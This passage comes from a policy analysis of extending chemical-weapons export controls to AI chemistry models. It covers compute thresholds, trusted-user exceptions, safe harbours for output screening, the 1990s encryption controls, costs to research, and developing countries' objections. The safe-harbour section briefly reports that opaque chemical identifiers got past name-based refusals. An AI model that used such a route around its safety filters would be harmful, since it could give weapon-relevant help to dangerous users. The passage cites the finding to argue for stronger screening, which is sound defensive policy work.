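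*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) provides further evidence that a model can be informative about chemicals missing from its training data. The paper compares several ways of making models less accurate for a sensitive group of data points, such as the most toxic compounds. Leaving those points out of the training data did not prevent the models from extrapolating to them. Two of the three experiments used artificial data, and the third predicted how readily real molecules dissolve in fats. Because the experiments did not measure toxicity, they show a general weakness of leaving data out but do not show how well a model would predict the toxicity of an unfamiliar nerve agent.

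Campbell and colleagues' alternative is to add random errors to the sensitive data points, which makes the trained model less reliable for that group. In one version, they replaced some molecules with structurally similar ones. A data-based entry could exempt models trained on data altered this way, so laboratories could share their results more freely. The main drawback is that a drug company using a toxicity predictor might then miss an accidentally dangerous compound. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that accurate predictors are critical to preventing such accidents, and they have not shown that their method works for every type of model.

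This exemption would not help a protective laboratory much, because the laboratory needs accurate predictions. A licence exception for approved defensive research would be more useful. Governments could help auditors check an exporter's training records by developing a chemical equivalent of the tools that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends for detecting highly sensitive biological data.

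Drafters could combine this definition with a capability test, for example by requiring both unpublished nerve-agent data and better performance than public models on that family of agents. Such an entry would leave out nearly all drug-discovery software and be the easiest of these options to defend, but it would still leave out the 2022 generator.

### Defining it by computing power

The computing power used to train a model is much easier to measure than the model's purpose or danger. A control list entry might, for example, cover "weights of models trained mainly on chemical data using more than 10²³ computational operations". This threshold comes from a 2023 US executive order that, according to *Cutting-edge AI tools revolutionizing scientific research in life sciences*, required companies to inform the government about models above it that were trained mainly on biological sequence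 data. The reporting requirement was not an export control, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The threshold of 10²³ operations is a thousand times lower than the one in the former entry 4E091, but it is still high for chemistry. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic normally used for training, so a server with eight of them would take nearly five months at full speed to reach the threshold. Training a small molecule generator may take only a day on one chip, or fewer than 10²⁰ operations.

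The entry would therefore cover a very large model for designing battery materials but not a small one tuned on nerve-agent data. Lowering the threshold enough to cover the small model would also bring in many student projects.

Supporters of a computing threshold could reply that regulators can adjust it and use it only to decide which models to test. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) recommends giving regulators some flexibility to revise the definition of biological models subject to oversight, and warns that trying to control "a vast swath of AI research" would probably do more harm than good. A threshold may be a sensible first filter in fields where dangerous capability requires very large models. In chemistry, it is the weakest of the four definitions because it would exclude many of the most worrying models from testing.

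### Licence exceptions for trusted users

Even a carefully drafted entry will cover some legitimate research. A licence exception could reduce the burden on this research by allowing certain exports without an individual application. For example, it could let developers send controlled weights to approved universities, companies and protective laboratories in AG countries, provided the recipients kept the weights secure and did not pass them on.

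Hosted tools could use a similar approach for individual answers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving dual-use outputs only to verified users. Current safeguards lack the real-world context of a request, so they refuse some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. Under the proposal, a verified toxicologist could receive a list of highly toxic structures that would be withheld from an anonymous customer. The proposal is a general framework. Verification would not stop an approved employee from misusing the answer.

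The Commerce Department's second letter to Anthropic exempted trusted partners. This is a partial precedent for an exception in the regulations, but the department granted the exemption privately and to selected organisations. A regulatory exception would have to state who qualified, so that a small company could apply on the same terms as a large one.

The rules would also have to be simple. Many governments issue general authorisations for less sensitive exports, but Brockmann and Héau report that smaller companies often struggle to tell whether they qualify and apply for individual licences instead. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) likewise argues that developers need more clarity before they can manage access to biological tools effectively. A chemistry start-up would find it easier to check an official list of approved institutions than to judge each customer's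 trustworthiness.

An exception under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would not cover models controlled under the American munitions rules. According to Lawfare, the EAR offer various exceptions for exports to allies, but the munitions rules have only narrow exemptions. If the State Department classified a model tuned for nerve agents as munitions data, its developer would probably need specific approval to share it even with a British defence laboratory.

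### Safe harbours for developers who screen outputs

A safe harbour protects a company from penalties if it follows specified precautions. The Law Reform Institute's calibrated standards and incentives for internal controls could take this form, though the institute does not use the term. A hosted retrosynthesis provider might qualify by verifying its customers, screening queries and answers, keeping logs and reporting suspicious requests. BIS would then not penalise it if the provider occasionally gave a controlled answer.

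A safe harbour would also stop the current American rules from disadvantaging providers that monitor their users, because a provider that acted on warning signs would have better legal protection than one that did not monitor.

The protection would be worth giving only if the screening worked reasonably well. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) argues that a filter must evaluate both the compound and the requested activity. Asking how to detect sarin is very different from asking for help making it, although both requests concern the same chemical. The paper also cites an earlier study in which opaque identifiers bypassed refusals that depended on a chemical's name. BIS should therefore require providers to screen by structure as well as name.

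Tools connected to automated laboratories would have to meet further conditions. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* recommends separating a model's ability to propose an action from permission to carry it out. It suggests precautions such as lists of allowed actions, restrictions on the chemicals in stock and an independent emergency stop. It also warns against relying solely on one generative model to approve another's actions, so approval by a second chatbot should not be enough to qualify a tool for the safe harbour.

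A safe harbour could conflict with a list entry worded like the ENFORCE Act, which counted a model's dangerous capabilities even if the developer had added safeguards. That rule is sensible because users who obtain the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Drafters could keep the rule for exports of weights and apply the safe harbour only to hosted services, where the provider controls the filter.

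Developers who publish their weights could not qualify by screening outputs, because they never see them. Campbell and colleagues note that external filters do not reduce the risks from open-source models.

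## Whether extended controls would work and what they would cost

Models that anyone can download are the starting point for the most common objection to extending export controls, which is that the new controls would be futile. Applied to chemistry, the argument has four premises:

1. Capable chemistry tools are already free to download anywhere in the world.
2. Anyone who lacks a particular tool can rebuild it cheaply from public data.
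3. A control on exporting copies therefore denies a weapons programme very little.
4. The hard steps in making a chemical weapon are obtaining the precursors and making the agent, and existing controls already address those.

If all four premises are true, extended controls would add almost no security, and even modest burdens would outweigh the benefit. If only the premise about laboratory work is true, denying someone a design tool would still achieve little, even if the control worked perfectly.

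### Which tools are already free

The first premise concerns what lawyers call foreign availability, meaning how far a buyer can get a comparable item from sources outside the control. For ordinary chemistry software, availability is very high. The drug company AstraZeneca has open-sourced a molecule generator, REINVENT, and a retrosynthesis tool, AiZynthFinder. In June 2025 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the company Recursion released Boltz-2, which predicts how tightly a small molecule will bind to a protein, under a licence that allows commercial use. The same month FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, published the weights of ether0, a language model trained to reason about chemistry problems and answer with molecules.

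These free tools perform well by the standards of drug discovery, but they can still be unreliable on unfamiliar poisons. Closed commercial models usually have the same weakness, so a buyer who switches to a free one may not lose much.

Competition is closer among general-purpose AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that several Chinese model families are now at or near the frontier. They point out that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to a choice of models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. That figure measures popularity, which depends heavily on price,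 and is weak evidence of how the models compare on difficult chemistry. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, more cautiously describes the Chinese alternatives as less advanced but capable and cheaper.

American policy does not currently restrict these models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the White House's 2026 framework for reviewing new models is voluntary and expressly does not restrict open models after their release. A lobbyist told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese ones. An entry on the American control list would have the same gap, because a Chinese developer that publishes its weights from China does not need an American licence.

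The premise does not hold for two kinds of model. The first is a model trained on unpublished data, such as a precursor manufacturer's plant records or a defence laboratory's measurements of nerve agents. The second is the most advanced hosted model, for as long as it outperforms open models.

### Whether a missing tool can be rebuilt

A recent case from structural biology shows how quickly outsiders can reproduce a restricted model. In May 2024 Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins together with the small molecules attached to them. At first outsiders could use it only through a website that limited what they could enter. About six months later, in November, an MIT team released Boltz-1, the predecessor of Boltz-2, with comparable accuracy and no ban on commercial use.

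The MIT team relied on DeepMind's detailed published description of its method and on a public database of the experimental structures needed for training. The job is much harder if either is missing. A small molecule generator needs less of both, because the methods are in textbooks and public databases hold millions of compounds. Training one also takes little compute, so the premise is sound for that kind of tool.

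The argument is unsound for a model whose value comes from secret data. Someone who wanted to rebuild a model of a precursor plant would first need the plant's records, which existing technology controls protect.

Cremean also notes that competitors can get round a control by reverse engineering open-weight models, and thieves by copying closed ones, because nobody can count software the way inspectors count warheads. The risk of theft is a reason for developers to guard their weights better, but it is a weak reason to let them export the weights freely, since governments keep controls on chemical precursors even when some are stolen.

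The third premise, that a control on copies denies little, therefore holds for ordinary generators and retrosynthesis tools, but not for the small number of models built on unpublished weapons-related data.

### How much AI helps with laboratory work

History supports the fourth premise. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own plant, but still struggled to make the agent. The OPCW experts also emphasise precursors, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge.

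Existing controls cover precursors and reactors but mostly not tacit knowledge, because it is in people's heads and much of it applies to all of chemistry. If an AI model could stand in for an experienced colleague, it would weaken the only one of these three barriers that customs officers have never been able to inspect.

AI developers have taken this possibility seriously. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 for an agent's biological and chemical capabilities. Neither company had shown that a novice could succeed with its model's help, and both were more worried about biology than chemistry. Their models have improved much since, so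 these judgements probably understate the help available now.

A model may suggest why an experiment failed, but the user still needs materials, equipment and enough skill to survive the work. Most of the risk from better advice also comes from general language models. A molecule generator returns structures and gives no laboratory guidance, so the premise remains strong for the tools that most proposals for chemistry controls cover.

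Export controls are least likely to stop the people who would gain most from such advice. A government weapons programme already employs chemists, while a small group may not. But a small group working in its own country, as Aum did in Japan, can use a tool sold there without any export taking place.

### Four replies

Supporters of controls can argue that delay is valuable even if a determined buyer will eventually get a substitute. This disputes the third premise, because delaying a programme still denies it something. Cremean reports this argument for advanced chips, where supporters of the 2022 American controls on China wanted time to build up domestic manufacturing. A former director of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC thought the controls would slow China by two to five years.

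How useful a delay is depends on how long it lasts and what defenders can do in the meantime. A three-month delay is useful against a model that finds software flaws, because companies can repair many of the flaws in that time, but developing a detector or treatment for an unfamiliar poison takes years. A short delay is therefore less useful in chemistry than in cybersecurity, and a long one is realistic only where the training data are scarce.

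A second reply is that controls bind companies and anyone who knowingly helps, even when they fail to stop some copies. It also counts against the third premise, that a copy of the program is all a customer wants. Customers also want updates, training, modifications and technical support, which a reputable vendor will refuse to supply if doing so is a crime.

This reply is correct, but it mostly supports controls that already exist. The American catch-all covers sales to a known weapons programme, and a separate rule covers support by US persons. A new list entry would require the vendor to get a licence even if it suspected nothing. In the European Union, it would also bring technical assistance with the listed software under Article 8, which may not cover it now. The Australia Group's "no undercut" policy would then apply to licence refusals. These are real gains for a narrow class of software,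 but listing a general modelling package would also lead to thousands of licence applications involving ordinary customers.

Cremean describes the same effect as a drawback. If controls cannot stop the information from spreading, they only subject American companies to fines and make them do the policing.

The third reply is that **hosted frontier models are hard to replace**. It contradicts the first two premises, because nobody can download such a model and few organisations could afford to train one. The provider can also cut off a suspicious user, which the publisher of a small generator cannot do. *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, is sceptical of export controls but reaches a related conclusion. It compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain, and recommends governing the points where people use models, such as cloud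 services, identity checks and monitoring tools.

That advice suits a hosted retrosynthesis service well, but it does not help with a generator running on someone's own computer, where no provider can monitor it. It also makes a rather weak case for *export* controls, because a provider that checks its users and screens its answers protects against dangerous customers at home as well as abroad. And if open models are only a few months behind, any particular hosted model will soon be replaceable.

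The last reply is that **listing an item sets a norm**. It is compatible with all four premises, but not with the unstated assumption that a control is useful only if it physically keeps something from someone. Vendors learn from the listing that governments regard the product as sensitive, officials have a reason to talk to developers, and companies find it harder to plead ignorance.

Many countries outside the Australia Group also use its control lists. Brockmann reports that most of the countries that have introduced export controls since the UN Security Council's 2004 resolution use some version of them. Some refer to the lists when drawing up their own, while others adopt the EU list, which incorporates them. An entry for chemistry models could therefore end up in the law of many countries that had no say in it. But a norm has to be respected as well as widely known. An entry that exporters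 regard as unenforceable, or that other governments regard as protection for Western companies, could damage the standing of the whole list.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has already tried to keep a widely useful kind of software from spreading. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption programs as munitions. Companies could generally export mass-market products only if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits, while American customers could buy versions with 128-bit keys.

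Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer can try them all. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key from Netscape's export browser in about eight days, using spare time on roughly 120 workstations. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for any computer to search.

Strong encryption spread despite export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Supporters later printed the source code as books, exported the books legally and scanned them into a computer in Europe. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries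 outside the United States.

The government relaxed the rules in steps. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control, and for a time it let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to most destinations after a technical review, and made it much easier to publish source code. American companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. Online shopping and banking also needed strong encryption, so weak products had become a security problem. The court cases over source code added to the pressure.

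Both sides of the argument about chemistry can cite the history of export controls on encryption. The controls failed to stop anyone who wanted strong encryption, as the futility argument predicts. But companies complied, and for several years most people outside North America used browsers with weak keys because that was what they were given. If the aim was to keep strong encryption from becoming the default, the controls partly succeeded by delaying it.

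Export controls on encryption continued to weaken security after they were relaxed. Many programs still supported the weak keys that the old rules had required for exported software. In 2015, fifteen years after those keys were last needed, researchers found that attackers could trick some browsers and websites into using them.

Export controls on encryption used an unusually clear technical threshold, the length of the key, and still did not work well. Chemistry models have no equivalent number, so a broad control on them would probably do worse. But encryption software is fully usable once installed, whereas a molecular design is useless to a weapons programme until someone makes the substance. Controls on precursors and equipment therefore give governments a second chance to stop the project, which they did not have with encryption.

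Almost everyone benefits from secure communications, but hardly anyone outside defence laboratories needs a model trained on unpublished nerve-agent data. The encryption precedent counts heavily against controlling general drug-discovery software, but much less against a control-list entry limited to such models.

### Costs for drug discovery and research

Nobody has published an estimate of what adding chemistry models to a control list would cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected few license applications for gene-synthesis software, but that software works with a few identifiable machines, whereas hundreds of companies and universities routinely use molecule generators.

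An example with invented numbers shows the problem with a broad entry. Suppose officials receive 5,000 applications a year to export such software, and five come from front companies for weapons programmes. If officials catch all five but also wrongly suspect 1 percent of the honest applicants, they will hold up about 50 legitimate exports, or ten for every front company caught. The other 4,945 honest applicants will still have had to fill in the forms and wait. Real officials would probably not catch all five front companies.

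The deemed-export rule might be the larger burden for universities. Cremean warns that it limits what code and information American researchers can share with foreign colleagues on the same AI project and discourages companies from hiring foreigners. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from MacroPolo, a research group, according to which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. They add that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on access by foreign nationals locks most of these engineers out of their own models.

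The share of staff affected must be smaller than the share born abroad, because the American rules do not treat citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, wherever they were born. It could still be a large part of a chemistry department, where many doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers are on temporary visas. Fundamental research intended for publication would remain exempt, so the burden would fall mainly on work with industrial partners who want to keep the results private.

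Lost sales are another cost. Cremean reports that American semiconductor companies lost 2.5 percent of their stock market value after the October 2022 chip controls, or about $130 billion in total, and that those cut off from Chinese customers did not find equally profitable ones elsewhere. Because companies fund much of their research from sales, critics fear that lower revenue will weaken their products and so reduce revenue further. The chip figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in chemistry, because China buys almost a third of the world's semiconductors and the chip controls were designed to block sales, whereas most applications to export chemistry software would presumably be approved.

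After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies sold record quantities of the same products there until their own governments adopted similar rules. A drug company that was denied an American molecule generator would find a European one even more easily. Agreeing on an Australia Group control would take longer than imposing an American one, but it would spread the cost among competitors and close off more of the alternatives.

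### The 18-day shutdown and its aftermath

The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows how a sudden, broad control can harm a model's users. Paying customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, in the middle of their work. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, told the court that losing access was eroding its viability, according to Rasser.

Competitors quickly took advantage of the order. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model called GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

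Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to the American policy. That is plausible for the advertising but not for the models, because a competitive model takes too long to train. Chinese open models had also been gaining users for well over a year. The order seems to have given rivals a good sales argument and may have affected when they released their models. The loss of trust is harder to measure and may matter more. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, published a post encouraging customers to use open-weight models so they could control their own fate.

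A pharmaceutical company may also prefer an installed program or an open model if a government can switch off a hosted design platform halfway through a project. Controls on hosted chemistry tools could thus push users towards software that no provider monitors, which is the opposite of what regulators want.

Rasser does not conclude that governments should do nothing. The proposal in *America Needs an Off-Ramp* is a statutory review agency with a graduated set of remedies:

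- a patch and monitoring for a narrow flaw in a model's safeguards
- narrower access and more logging for a moderate risk of misuse
- temporary restrictions for a dangerous capability whose safeguards users can bypass
- an emergency order for an acute threat to national security

In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and 30 days to issue a written decision, and an order would lapse if the government missed a deadline. Under such a system, a retrosynthesis provider whose filter failed for one family of compounds would have to fix the filter and keep better logs, but would not have to block every foreign chemist.

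The agency would need money and staff. Rasser reports that the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would be its technical core, has about 30 employees, and that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year by one outside estimate. The proposal also includes a 30-day review before each release, which may be manageable for a few frontier developers but would make little sense for the many small chemistry models that academic groups publish.

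### The dispute over peaceful uses

Many developing countries also object to export controls on chemistry because they consider them unfair. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) gives them a legal argument. It grants members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and scientific and technical information for purposes the treaty permits. Members may not maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their treaty obligations and would impede trade or the development of chemistry for peaceful ends.

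According to Brockmann, the dispute began before the treaty entered into force. Non-aligned states argued that Article XI would prohibit barriers to the chemical trade, while Australia Group participants replied that their controls were consistent with the treaty and helped prevent proliferation. Tension eased in the early 2000s, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 persuaded more governments that export controls could help keep weapons from terrorists.

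China has since revived the argument at the United Nations. It introduced General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and support grew from 78 votes to 94 and then 105, according to SIPRI (2024). The United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports* records that China's representative complained in the 2022 debate of unreasonable restrictions on developing countries. The 2024 text was sharper than the earlier ones about such restrictions, which it described as increasing, but it dropped the demand that the export control groups let all states participate.

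Opposition was substantial too. At the committee stage in 2024, the committee kept one paragraph of the preamble by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. No Australia Group participant has voted for any of these three resolutions, although India abstained each time. Kazakhstan, which follows the group's guidelines without being a participant, voted for all of them.

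The General Assembly adopted a fourth resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), a Chinese news report by Yicai on the earlier committee vote, says the text urges states to avoid restrictions inconsistent with their international obligations. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on December 4, 2026* (2026), China's spokesperson linked the resolution to the rapid development of AI and accused unnamed countries of drawing an "iron curtain" of technology. A new control on chemistry models would very likely be cited as an example.

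China has its own interests here, since it is the main target of American chip controls. But SIPRI thinks the votes reflect wider grievances among developing countries, including some about sanctions and national measures that the Australia Group does not control. It adds that sanctions often obstruct technology transfers more than export controls do.

The Australia Group answers that licensing is an effective way to carry out the treaty's own ban on helping anyone acquire chemical weapons, and that it encourages legitimate trade. Its measures are meant to be practical and not to impede normal commerce, and the group says they affect sales to only "a small number of countries" where there is evidence of interest in such weapons or a risk of diversion to terrorists. Western governments add that countries with good export controls tend to trade more in advanced technology. SIPRI describes this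 as a correlation, and it may arise partly because countries with advanced industries have more reason to adopt controls.

The Australia Group has the better legal argument. Article XI rules out only restrictions incompatible with the treaty, which does not oblige any member to transfer a particular technology. The claim that the controls affect only a small number of countries is less convincing. It may be true of licence refusals, but the requirement to apply for a licence covers many more countries. Under American rules, most items controlled for chemical weapons reasons need a licence for export to countries outside the group, including Brazil, South Africa and most of Africa and Asia.

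For a reactor, that means one application for an expensive purchase that takes months anyway. For software, it could mean that a university in Nairobi waits for permission to use a drug-discovery program that a university in Brussels can download the same afternoon. Article XI expressly mentions scientific and technical information, so a broad entry for chemistry models would strengthen the treaty complaint more than the equipment list does. It could also undermine the norm that supporters hope to create. SIPRI warns that emerging economies may become less willing to adopt the export control groups' standards, which spread only if other countries choose to use them. An entry limited to models trained on unpublished nerve-agent data would avoid most of these problems, because medical researchers have no use for them.
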